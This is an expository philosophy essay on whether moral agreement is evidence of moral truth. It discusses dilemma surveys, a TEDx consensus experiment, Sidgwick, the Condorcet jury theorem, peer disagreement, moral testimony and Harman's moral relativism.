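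The results show a good deal of agreement. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young, and these held across different cultural groups. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. The general pattern was the same in every country, but the strength of people's preferences differed substantially.

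Studies like these can exaggerate disagreement, partly because researchers deliberately choose dilemmas that bring values into conflict. They don't run large experiments on questions that almost everyone would answer the same way, such as whether a car should swerve to hit a pedestrian when the road ahead is clear.

The other problem is that researchers typically make people choose between two options and infer from the choices what matters to them, as *How does the method change what we measure?* explains. Suppose that everyone in one town rates swerving at 5.1 out of 10 and staying in lane at 4.9, and that everyone in another town gives the reverse ratings. The towns barely disagree, but if they have to choose, everyone in the first town and nobody in the second will choose to swerve. A forced choice also hides the people who think that both options are equally bad or who want a different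 one. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey, in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being.

Forced choices are still useful. If researchers let people rate every value separately, many will say that all are very important, and the researchers won't learn what those people would do about the sheep. It would help to ask people how strongly they prefer each option and to let them answer "neither".

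### Reaching agreement in two minutes

These studies all describe what people think before anyone has tried to change their minds. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when people who disagree talk to each other, using audiences at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (3,288 people) and a TED conference in Vancouver (582).

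The Buenos Aires audience judged four acts: two siblings secretly having sex once, using contraception; parents smothering a crying baby to save the rest of the family from soldiers; a couple ending a pregnancy at 20 weeks; and researchers deleting an apparently self-aware AI that had asked them not to. Participants rated how acceptable each act was from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. The Vancouver audience did the same for the AI case and for a company that lets parents select their children's height, intelligence and other traits.

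Opinions were strongly divided. Between 34 and 56 per cent of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the case. But judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests, nearly three quarters of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended in agreement.

Groups agreed more often when their ratings were close together, and also when the person in the middle was confident in a moderate view and the people on either side were unsure of theirs. The doubts of the person who found the act least acceptable seemed to matter most. A moderate rating needn't be a sign of indecision, since almost a third of those who rated the abortion at exactly 5 were highly confident. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

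The researchers compared this explanation with majority rule. If groups followed the majority, three people with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than three with ratings of 0, 5 and 10, but evenly spread groups agreed slightly more often. This is fairly weak evidence, because some people drift towards the middle when they answer a question a second time. To check this, the researchers had 98 students rate the cases twice without discussion, then combined their answers into imaginary groups of three. Evenly spread groups converged more here too, but a confident person in the middle made no difference. The mediator's influence therefore seems to come from the conversation. However, confidence was not randomly assigned, so confident moderates might just be better at arguing.

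When people in Buenos Aires gave private ratings afterwards, 45.5 per cent of those with extreme views had changed them, compared with 12.8 per cent of the students who hadn't talked to anyone. This suggests that the groups hadn't only compromised to get the task done. But talking didn't reliably make groups more moderate. The average rating moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5 per cent of the discussions and away from it in 41.1 per cent.

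The rating a group agreed on depended most on its middle member, who wasn't always a moderate. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3, but the middle member is at 9 and will tend to pull the others toward that rating. If the middle member had been at 5, the group would probably have agreed on a much lower rating.

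## Is moral agreement evidence of moral truth?

Nearly three quarters of the groups in Buenos Aires agreed on a rating within two minutes, but this does not show that their ratings were correct, because they had little time and some reason to compromise. Agreement is more impressive when many people have thought hard about a question separately and reached the same answer. Even then, their agreement is evidence for the answer only if they would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false.

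### Sidgwick's four tests

Henry Sidgwick wanted ethics to rest on self-evident principles, which a person can see to be true without inferring them from anything else. But a principle can seem self-evident and still be false. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, therefore sets four tests:

- Its terms must be clear and precise.
- It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
- It must be consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident.
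- Nobody whose judgement is as trustworthy as one's own may deny it.

The second test guards against mistaking custom for insight. Sidgwick points out that people often see what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, although the only authority on etiquette is the custom of polite society. The fourth test is the absence of disagreement. If two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and someone with no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in her own can't be certain that she is right. Sidgwick calls the absence of disagreement an "indispensable negative condition" of certainty, so a principle must pass this test to be certain, but passing doesn't prove it.

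Sidgwick applied the tests to the rules of ordinary morality and found that the rules couldn't pass the first and fourth together. Almost everyone accepts "keep your promises", but Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, recalls the questions Sidgwick asked to make the rule precise. Is a promise still binding if circumstances have changed radically and the person it was made to has died, and so can't release the promisor? It's also unclear whether gratitude requires us to repay a favour according to how much it helped us or how much effort it took. People who accept the same vague rule answer these questions differently.

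Sidgwick still thought ordinary morality might be "perfectly adequate" for common people in common circumstances, because most of what each rule requires is clear even if its boundaries aren't. This seems right. The wide agreement on promises is some evidence that we should normally keep them, but it isn't evidence about whether we should keep promises to the dead.

Sidgwick also thought that a few more abstract principles passed. The most important was an axiom of benevolence, that each of us is morally bound to give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless that good is smaller or harder to know or achieve. Hurka objects that Sidgwick barely tested this axiom. As evidence of consensus, Sidgwick cited only two people, the philosophers Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant.

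Hurka also argues that the axiom has two readings. On the weaker one, we should promote everyone's good *other things being equal*. Many people, including Kant, would accept that, but it doesn't lead to utilitarianism because other duties may outweigh it. On the stronger one, we should *always* do what is best for everyone. That leads to utilitarianism, but it permits killing an innocent person whenever this would produce slightly greater benefits for others, and most people reject that. So, as with promises, agreement on the axiom weakens when someone makes it precise.

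Sidgwick may have meant something in between, such as a ban on favouring ourselves when we are trying to do good. Kant could perhaps have accepted this too. But many parents think it is permissible to favour their own children, so this version doesn't clearly pass the fourth test either.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (2018), an article named after Sidgwick's book, Crisp accepts the fourth test and finds that very little passes it. One principle that passes is that everyone has a reason to minimize undeserved suffering in their own life. Crisp thinks enough people agree on this that we can perhaps say we know it. But the principle that everyone has a reason to minimize *other* people's suffering fails, because egoists deny it. Crisp believes the egoists are mistaken but sees no way to show that they are all worse judges. Crisp concludes that we have some moral knowledge, but not much, and that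 philosophers should argue less like opponents and more like lost cavers who all want to find the way out.

That argument is sensible, but its conclusion is more pessimistic than necessary. Crisp's version of the test lets a few competent dissenters prevent everyone else from knowing something, whereas Sidgwick designed his tests for the highest degree of certainty, which people rarely need. If nearly everyone who has thought about other people's suffering believes they have a reason to relieve it, the egoists' dissent might lower our confidence only slightly. The right amount depends on how reliable these people are and whether they reached their views independently.

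### When a majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet discovered a result that is now called the *Condorcet jury theorem*, although it was Laplace who first proved it formally, in 1812. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number of people, *n*, vote on it. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is:

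Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. In larger groups the advantage grows, but if individuals do worse than chance, it reverses:

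| Number of people | Majority right if each is 60% accurate | Majority right if each is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, points out that widespread prejudices such as racism and sexism could make people do worse than a coin toss on moral and political questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, note as a reason for optimism that anyone who learned she was usually wrong could do better by reversing all her judgements. This works for someone who keeps losing bets on football, but it helps much less in ethics, because a person with a moral prejudice may never get a result that shows she was wrong.

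The theorem also gives implausibly high probabilities. If 100,000 voters are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.9999999999. No electorate is that reliable, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

### What shared influences do

The main problem is that people who agree may not have reached their judgments independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It forbids them to talk to each other, so that no one can copy anyone else. But they all read the same misleading figures about the health of the banks and interpret them with the same mistaken theories. If one adviser is wrong, the others probably are too. Asking another hundred economists with the same figures and theories wouldn't help much.

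Dietrich and Spiekermann treat people's judgements as independent only once we hold fixed the question and every influence those people share. People's accuracy then varies from one question to another. On most questions the shared evidence supports the right answer, but on some it is misleading, and most people get those wrong.

Suppose that individuals are 80 per cent reliable on 70 per cent of questions, and 30 per cent reliable on the rest. One person is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65 per cent of the time. A very large majority is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches only 70 per cent:

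| Number of people | Majority right on easier questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 69% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 72% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 70% |

The best group here has nine members. A larger group does almost no better on the easier questions, and on the misleading ones it loses the small chance of reaching the right answer through a few lucky votes.

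Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups keep improving if, for any level of accuracy above 50 per cent, questions on which people are that accurate are at least as common as questions on which they are equally far below 50 per cent. The example breaks this condition because people are 30 per cent accurate on some questions and 70 per cent accurate on none. If they were 20 per cent accurate on the misleading questions instead, the condition would hold and the group's accuracy would rise steadily towards 70 per cent. The group's accuracy would not approach certainty in either case.

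Large groups can even be much less accurate than individuals. In another of their examples, people are 99 per cent accurate on half the questions and 49 per cent accurate on the other half. One person is right 74 per cent of the time, while the majority of a huge group is right only about half the time.

Copying can do similar damage. *Jury Theorems* describes a result about groups in which each of the other members has some chance of following an opinion leader. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, and that each follower has a 20 per cent chance of adopting the leader's view. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right only if she thinks for herself and gets the answer right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because that is less than half, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is.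 A group of millions would then be no more reliable than one person, even though each follower usually thinks for herself.

### Are moral judgements independent enough?

Sidgwick thought that people trust scientific findings largely because they believe other experts have checked the evidence for themselves. People don't usually form their moral beliefs this way. Most learned as children that stealing is wrong, from parents who had learned it from theirs, and never did anything like an independent check.

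The philosopher Neil Levy argues that when people publicly display their moral views, their numbers and confidence provide evidence for those views. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner respond by reviewing evidence that people adjust their opinions to those around them. In one American study, 26 per cent of liberals said they wanted to restrict immigration when asked directly, but a less obtrusive method put the figure at 71 per cent. Someone who counted public statements would have misjudged what most of this group thought.

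People who conform to a group sometimes believe what they say. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, participants made mistakes 1 per cent of the time when they weren't influenced by others, and 37 per cent of the time when several people had agreed on a wrong answer. Hill and Garner cite a review of such studies, which found that whether the group would learn a participant's answer made no significant difference to conformity. They infer that many participants trusted the group more than their own eyes.

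Hill and Garner are right that we can't just count public declarations. But their evidence doesn't show that private moral judgements are unreliable, or even that conformity always makes them worse. Someone who adopts her neighbours' view that cruelty is wrong has probably improved her opinions, but she hasn't added to the evidence that cruelty is wrong.

Schamberger tests the theorem's assumptions indirectly, by considering what democracies decide. If moral facts are the same everywhere, and legislators meet the theorem's conditions, parliaments should usually reach the same decisions. Yet they differ on euthanasia, drugs and same-sex marriage, and even more on economic and social policy. Schamberger accepts that countries' different circumstances might explain some of this, but imagines British and American politicians settling in each other's countries and exchanging seats. They would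 probably change a great many laws, even though each country's circumstances had stayed the same.

This seems a good argument against the general claim that democratic majorities reliably find the moral truth. It is weaker as an argument about morality alone, because British and American politicians also disagree about the effects of taxes and prison sentences. Majorities could also still be reliable on particular questions. Schamberger acknowledges that Western democracies agree about slavery and freedom of religion, and that we have good reasons to think they are right.

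We should therefore ask how an agreement came about before deciding how much weight to give it. It deserves more weight if people reached it from different traditions, if it goes against the interests of many who accept it, and if those who are burdened by a practice had a chance to object. A few traditions that condemned a practice separately may be better evidence than millions of people who all learned to condemn it from the same source.

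Discussion makes people's views less independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it can still make a group more reliable by giving its members better evidence. If discussion turned a third of the misleading questions in the earlier example into easier ones, the accuracy of a large majority would approach 80 per cent instead of 70, which is more than the group could gain by adding members.

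### When an equal disagrees

*The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that everyone owes $35. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $40. It seems that the first should stop believing her answer until they have checked. The two are *epistemic peers*, meaning they are equally likely to be right about the question. *Conciliationism* is the view that when our peers are fairly evenly divided and about equally confident, we should suspend judgement.

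If 19 out of 20 friends calculated $35 and one got a different figure, the obvious explanation would be that the one had made a mistake. Suppose that four people independently answer a yes-or-no question, that neither answer is more likely at the start, and that each person is 80 per cent reliable. Each judgement multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If two people disagree, their judgements cancel out and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If three agree and one dissents, the odds are 4³ to 4, or 16 to 1, in favour of the majority, which is therefore right with a probability of 94 per cent. But if two of the three had copied the third, there would be only two independent judgements, and the probability would be 50 per cent again.

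Many moral questions resemble the case of the two friends. Cosker-Rowland cites surveys in which Americans split almost evenly on abortion and the death penalty. In another survey, political philosophers split exactly evenly on whether justice requires equality. If conciliationism is true, many people should be much less sure of their moral views than they are.

Some philosophers resist this conclusion. Kieran Setiya imagines a community whose members are as intelligent as we are and share all our non-moral beliefs, but who think it right to kill innocent people brutally for the pleasure of the many. He thinks we should condemn these people, not compromise with them. Cosker-Rowland agrees but denies that they are our peers, because knowing the same ordinary facts as we do is not evidence that they are as likely as we are to be right about morality.

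This reply risks letting us dismiss anyone who disagrees with us. Adam Elga comes close to accepting this for many of the most heated disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about whether human beings have souls and how much rights matter. When they set aside their reasoning about abortion itself, they may have no common ground left from which to judge each other as equals. Cosker-Rowland answers that they still agree about a great deal, such as the wrongness of slavery and of torturing innocent people for fun. Some disputes are also much more isolated, as when someone disagrees with a thoughtful friend about the moral status of animals but agrees with them about almost everything else.

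This seems the right test because it lets us judge people by their views on *other* moral questions. But the people who most clearly count as our peers are then those who already share most of our views, often because they had a similar upbringing. Their agreement adds little, since they probably have the same blind spots, but disagreement from them should worry us more because we can't easily attribute it to a difference in background.

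We can settle many disagreements about the weather by consulting forecasters, who have a record of successful predictions, but no comparable record shows who is right about purely moral questions. Some philosophers conclude that disagreement undermines moral knowledge in particular. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll reply that demanding an independent check would also rule out knowledge we clearly have. Young-earth creationists reject the usual experts on the age of the Earth, and some think that God planted the fossils, so there is no check that both sides accept. Yet we still know that the Earth is very old. This reply works against a strict demand for a check that both sides accept, but forecasters still have a kind of evidence for their expertise that moral philosophers lack.

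Losing confidence in a moral view can also affect what we should do. In Cosker-Rowland's example, a police officer at a shooting range has no good reason to rule out a cleaner behind the targets, so she shouldn't shoot. By the same reasoning, someone who can't justify her belief that eating meat is permissible perhaps shouldn't eat it. The argument is strongest when one option is clearly safe. It gives little help to a doctor with too few drugs, because whatever she does will wrong somebody according to some moral view.

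### Taking moral beliefs on trust

If other people's opinions can make us less sure of our own, perhaps we can also adopt moral beliefs just because someone reliable holds them. We constantly form other beliefs this way, as when we trust a train timetable without verifying it. But many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing euthanasia is permissible solely because one's partner says so.

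*Pessimists* about moral testimony think that relying on it is problematic in a way that relying on a timetable isn't, and *optimists* deny this. Lee, Robson and Sinclair describe several reasons for pessimism in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. One is that moral judgements should involve feelings, such as resentment or sympathy, which are hard to acquire by being told something. Another is that someone who takes a moral belief on trust doesn't understand *why* it is true. She may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so her action has less moral worth.

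Lee and colleagues explore a middle position, that testimony can justify revising a moral judgement but not forming one. A peer's disagreement may be a sign that we have misread our own evidence, and we can respond by becoming less confident or suspending judgement. The usual reasons for pessimism about moral testimony don't rule this out, because someone who only becomes less sure that euthanasia is permissible hasn't adopted a new belief that she doesn't understand.

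This compromise is attractive but hard to maintain when confidence comes in degrees. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that an act is permissible, and two peers, each 80 per cent reliable, independently tell her that it is wrong. Her odds that the act is permissible should fall from 4:1 to 1:4, leaving her 80 per cent confident that it is wrong. If testimony can lower her confidence this far, it has given her good grounds for a new judgement. A pessimist could insist that she only suspend judgement, but then she would be ignoring some of her evidence.

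The worry about understanding is more convincing as an account of what we should aim for than as a reason to ignore good advice. Ideally, Daniel would have seen for himself why Mrs Lane's fear mattered. But if he couldn't, and Ruth told him not to operate, he should have listened. His decision might have had less moral worth than Ruth's, but whether he operated would have mattered much more to Mrs Lane.

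### Does agreement count against moral realism?

Besides asking whether agreement supports particular moral judgements, philosophers argue about whether it supports *moral realism*, the view that some moral judgements are true and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The usual argument against realism starts from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people hold opposite opinions about the same things and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

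In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) reverses this argument. He argues that if moral facts existed independently of our minds, we would expect a lot of moral disagreement. We don't find much, so he concludes that moral realism is false.

The first premise is less strange than it sounds, because people often disagree about facts that are independent of them and hard to detect, as they did for centuries about the structure of the solar system. Moral facts would presumably be hard to detect too. The second premise is less secure, because surveys find much more agreement on general values than on how to rank them.

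The blog post *the argument from agreement* (2020) replies that realism implies that moral facts don't depend on our agreeing about them, and that this implies nothing about how much we will agree. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, similarly argues that neither agreement nor disagreement counts against realism.

The reply seems right as long as we have no view about how well people detect moral facts. Suppose realism is true. If people are good at detecting moral facts, the probability of wide agreement might be 0.9, and if they are bad at it, 0.1. If we have no idea which they are, the overall probability is 0.5. Now suppose realism is false. People might still agree because they have similar needs, or they might disagree because there is nothing to discover. If we give these possibilities the same figures, the probability is again 0.5, so agreement doesn't favour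 either side. Sauer needs a reason to think realists should expect people to be bad at detecting moral facts, and opponents who appeal to disagreement need a reason to think the opposite.

Singh also argues that the appeal to disagreement among philosophers is self-defeating. Philosophers disagree about realism too, so if lasting disagreement among experts showed that there was no fact of the matter, there would be no fact about whether realism is false.

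Some realists think that agreement is evidence for their view, especially when it grows over time. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, reports Michael Huemer's argument that the worldwide shift towards liberal values is best explained by people discovering moral truths. Hopster argues that the history better fits the view that there are no such truths. Hassan quotes a related claim from Michael Smith, that moral argument tends to produce agreement and would therefore lead fully rational people to converge. But people can converge on mistakes. Schamberger points to the recent rise of nationalism in many countries, which most political philosophers presumably don't regard as moral progress.

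Realists also need to address explanations of agreement that don't rely on moral truth. Curry and colleagues predicted their seven widely shared values from what helps people cooperate. If they are right, the need to cooperate is a shared influence on everyone's moral judgements, like the banking figures that misled the economists.

However, a shared influence need not mislead. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine people in London who guess whether the streets are wet in Windsor, about twenty miles away, by looking at their own weather. The same clouds influence all their guesses, but the guesses are still fairly accurate because clouds over London often mean rain in Windsor. If what helps people cooperate is usually right, moral agreement could be good evidence in the same way. But we would need some other argument to show this, because people's agreement on it could itself come from the need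 to cooperate.

### Is our own society committing a grave wrong?

Many past societies agreed on practices that now seem appalling, such as slavery. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments that our own society is probably doing something just as serious without recognizing it.

The first argument is inductive. Most other societies have been unknowingly guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing, so ours probably is too. The argument relies on our own moral judgement to say that past societies were wrong, but this doesn't undermine it, because we can be right about slavery and wrong about something else, as many opponents of slavery were about the rights of women.

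A better objection is that our society may be unlike the others. It has learned from some of their mistakes, and in many countries people can now vote and complain publicly when others mistreat them. This makes some kinds of unnoticed wrong less likely, but it doesn't help much when the victims can't complain to us because they are animals, live abroad or haven't been born yet. The past societies are also not independent cases. Many inherited slavery and the subjection of women from each other, so a hundred societies with the same failing might be only a few separate pieces of evidence. The argument gives us a good reason to take the possibility of unnoticed wrong in our own society seriously, but it doesn't give us a precise probability.

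Williams's second argument is disjunctive. There are many different ways in which our practices could turn out to be horribly wrong. Even if each one seems unlikely, it may not be unlikely that *at least one* of them is. If there are *n* possible wrongs, each with an independent probability *p*, the probability that our society is committing at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose we think of ten candidates, perhaps including how we treat farm animals, prisoners and refugees, and give each a probability of 5 per cent. If they are independent, the probability that at least one qualifies is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fourteen candidates it is just over half.

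These figures depend on the candidates being independent, and some of them aren't. If we are wrong about how to treat pigs, we are probably wrong about cows as well, so listing them separately shouldn't raise the total much. If the ten candidates were either all true or all false, the probability would be only 5 per cent. If no two of them could be true together, as with punishing criminals far too harshly and far too leniently, it would be 50 per cent. A reasonable estimate is probably somewhere in between, but it depends heavily on the 5 per cent given to each candidate, which is little more than a guess.

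Almost everyone in our society thinks these practices are acceptable, but this should lower that guess much less than the size of the majority suggests. On Condorcet's assumptions, such wide agreement would be overwhelming evidence that the practices are acceptable. But people in one society share much of their upbringing, and many of them benefit from the practices. In the earlier example with shared influences, even an enormous majority was wrong about 30 per cent of the questions.

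It doesn't follow that unpopular moral views are usually right. For every minority that was right about slavery, many others were mistaken, and unpopular views can't all be right because they contradict each other. Williams advises treating the search for our moral mistakes as urgent, and saving resources and staying flexible so that we can correct them quickly when we find them. This seems sensible even if the probability of a catastrophe is well below half, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

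## Does a shared moral frame decide what is right?

A whole society can be wrong about how to treat prisoners or farm animals only if something besides its own agreement makes acts right or wrong. Moral relativists deny that any single standard of this kind exists. In *Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman compares right and wrong with motion. A passenger seated on a moving train is at rest relative to her carriage and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Harman argues that an act can likewise be right relative to one moral frame and wrong relative to another, and that no act is right or wrong absolutely.

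The two imaginary villages disagreed about whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep. On Harman's view, reporting him is wrong relative to one village's frame and right relative to the other's, and neither village is mistaken.

Moral relativism holds that two people can be subject to different moral demands without any deeper demand on both of them that explains the difference. This is a stronger claim than that circumstances matter. In an example from Harman (1978), *What is Moral Relativism?*, Jack should drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but only because both should follow local law and custom. Relativism also doesn't imply that every answer is as good as any other. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, compares this with diet. Someone short of calcium should eat dairy products and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid them, but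 each can still be wrong about what to eat.

LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* bases the case for relativism on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown one set to be valid for everyone. These observations don't prove that no such set exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) names Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong as prominent defenders of some form of relativism, and notes that many other philosophers are quite critical of it.

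### Morality as an unspoken agreement

For Harman, a group's moral frame comes from an agreement among its members. Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, explains that people agree in this sense when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. They need not have made the agreement formally or remember making it. Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, uses David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who keep adjusting to each other until they row at the same rate, usually between the rates they would each have preferred.

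Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people can't negotiate about morality unless they already have moral ideas. Boghossian is not a relativist but defends Harman on this point in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*. A group could establish a norm without words, by punishing people who break it, teaching children to keep it and encouraging anger at offenders.

Harman's main evidence is that most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. A doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, although doctors have a duty to save as many patients as they can. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since sympathy would seem to favour the five. Harman thinks it makes sense if morality is a bargain between people with unequal power and resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rich and the poor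 are considering three rules:

| Rule | Gain to the rich | Gain to the poor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody harms anyone | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone helps others as much as possible | −30 | 60 |
| Everyone helps others when it costs little | 2 | 15 |

Both sides gain from the ban on harm, so both accept it. The rich refuse the demanding rule about helping, and the two sides settle for the weak one. If the groups are the same size, a utilitarian would prefer the demanding rule, because its total gain is 30 and the weak rule's is 17. So the bargain explains why ordinary morality bans harm but requires only limited help, which utilitarianism has trouble explaining.

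Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, doubts that real bargaining would have this result. The poor usually outnumber the rich, which gives them some power too. Infants have no bargaining power, but people count killing them as a serious harm. Harman's example of the doctor is also a problem, because rich and poor are about equally likely to need a new organ. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will be healthy, but not which one. Each has a five in six chance of surviving if doctors may take the healthy person's organs, and a one in six chance if they may not. Purely self-interested bargainers, rich or poor, should therefore let the doctor operate.

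Harman's partial answer, which follows Thomas Hobbes, is that nobody can sincerely intend not to defend her own life, because she knows she would resist when the time came. The six therefore couldn't sincerely agree to lie still. But this explains only why the healthy patient may fight back, not why the doctor must leave her alone if she is asleep.

Lomasky also argues that people would trust the bargain's results less if they learned about it. Someone who discovers that her duty to help the poor is weak only because the rich wouldn't accept a stronger one will probably start to wonder whether it should be stronger. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky replies that Harman offered relativism as the best explanation of our moral intuitions, so Harman can't discard the intuitions that count against it. Lomasky seems to have the stronger argument, although Harman did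 say that he meant the bargain to explain the weak duty to help, not to endorse it.

### How far does the comparison with motion go?

In physics, simple laws connect one frame with another. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, then:

speed relative to the platform = speed relative to the train + speed of the train = 1 + 30 = 31 metres per second

(At very high speeds the sum needs a correction from Einstein's theory, which also lets us calculate whether events that are simultaneous in one frame are simultaneous in another.) If we know the passenger's speed in one frame and how the two frames are moving relative to each other, we can work out her speed in the other. This is why we can treat the two speeds as descriptions of the same walk.

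The two villages have no similar connection, so even if we know that the first forbids a son to report his father, we can't infer what the second requires. We could work out the second village's verdict from the facts of the theft and that village's own principles, but then we wouldn't be using the first village's verdict.

The lack of translation laws doesn't refute relativism, but it makes moral frames look less like frames of reference and more like the rules of different games. Harman later made the same comparison in a passage that Boghossian quotes, where whether something deserves a penalty depends on which version of football people are playing. But two teams who arrive expecting different versions must choose one before they can start, and they can't use either rulebook to decide which. The passenger and a man on the platform never have to agree on her speed, but a son from one village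 whose father is in the other still has to decide whether to report him.

In *Relativism about Morality*, Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison with motion fails for a deeper reason. Unlike a platform, a moral code is a set of opinions about right and wrong, so "stealing is wrong according to this code" describes the code and not the stealing. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that there was no such thing, they stopped believing in it instead of concluding that it exists relative to the old theory. Boghossian argues that someone who denies absolute right and wrong should likewise conclude that nothing is right or wrong, instead of calling what is left relative morality.

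Boghossian's *What is Relativism?* adds a dilemma about what a moral code contains. Suppose it contains general claims such as "stealing is wrong". A relativist thinks nothing is simply wrong, so she must regard both this claim and the particular claim that it is wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car as false as they stand. It is hard to see how anyone could live by a code she believes to be false. Worse, if it is false that slavery is prohibited, it seems to follow that slavery is permitted, which is itself an absolute moral claim.

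The relativist might instead say that such claims are *incomplete*, like "Tom is taller than". But then the claims in the code are incomplete too. If only a code can complete them, we need a second code to complete the first, and so on without end.

A code could also consist of commands, such as "Don't steal!", which are neither true nor false. Boghossian objects that a command can require or forbid something but can't merely permit it, and that it isn't clear what would make some commands *moral* ones.

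Harman's account of agreement suggests a way to avoid much of this. If a frame consists of intentions, people can accept it without believing anything false, because intending not to steal isn't making a claim about stealing. An act could count as permitted if the shared intentions don't rule it out. But Boghossian's last question is still a good one. In his 1975 paper, Harman deliberately sets aside how moral agreements differ from the conventions of traffic or etiquette, and that difference matters to anyone who thinks cruelty is worse than bad manners.

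### Does a relative judgement tell anyone what to do?

Educating girls is right according to Boghossian's moral code and wrong according to the Taliban's. Boghossian points out that everyone can accept both of these claims, whatever they think about educating girls. A father can therefore accept both and still not know whether to send his daughter to school. Boghossian considers adding that the speaker accepts the code, but thinks this only describes the speaker's state of mind.

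Harman answers by building reasons into the definition of a frame. In Harman's *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the moral framework that applies to a person is a set of demands that she has strong reasons to follow. The 1975 paper analyses "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

Here *A* is the agent, *D* is an act, *C* is the considerations that bear on it, and *M* is a set of motivating attitudes, which Harman thinks come from an agreement. The formula means roughly that, given A's attitudes M and the considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D. Suppose the father has agreed with others to give all children an equal chance. Someone who tells him he ought to send his daughter to school is then pointing to a reason he already has. People can also make such judgements from outside a frame, as when someone says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek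 but that he himself plans to hit back.

So relative judgements can guide only people who share the frame. Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Inc. whose job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. The killer grew up despising everyone outside the organisation, and appeals to Ortcutt's welfare make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, because this implies that he has a reason not to. We can still call him a criminal and the killing terrible. Similarly, Harman says that Hitler was evil, but that "it was wrong of him to order the murder of the Jews" sounds too weak.

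Saying that Hitler shouldn't have done it does sound weak, but a weak remark can be true. Calling the Atlantic damp is an odd understatement, but it is true. Harman tries to show that the remark about Hitler sounds odd because he was beyond the reach of moral considerations, not because of the scale of his crime. He uses Stalin as a comparison. An admirer might believe that Stalin ordered mass killings with anguish, to prevent something worse, and it seems natural to say that Stalin, seen this way, shouldn't have done it. This is some evidence for Harman's account of how people talk, but much weaker evidence that Hitler had no reason to stop.

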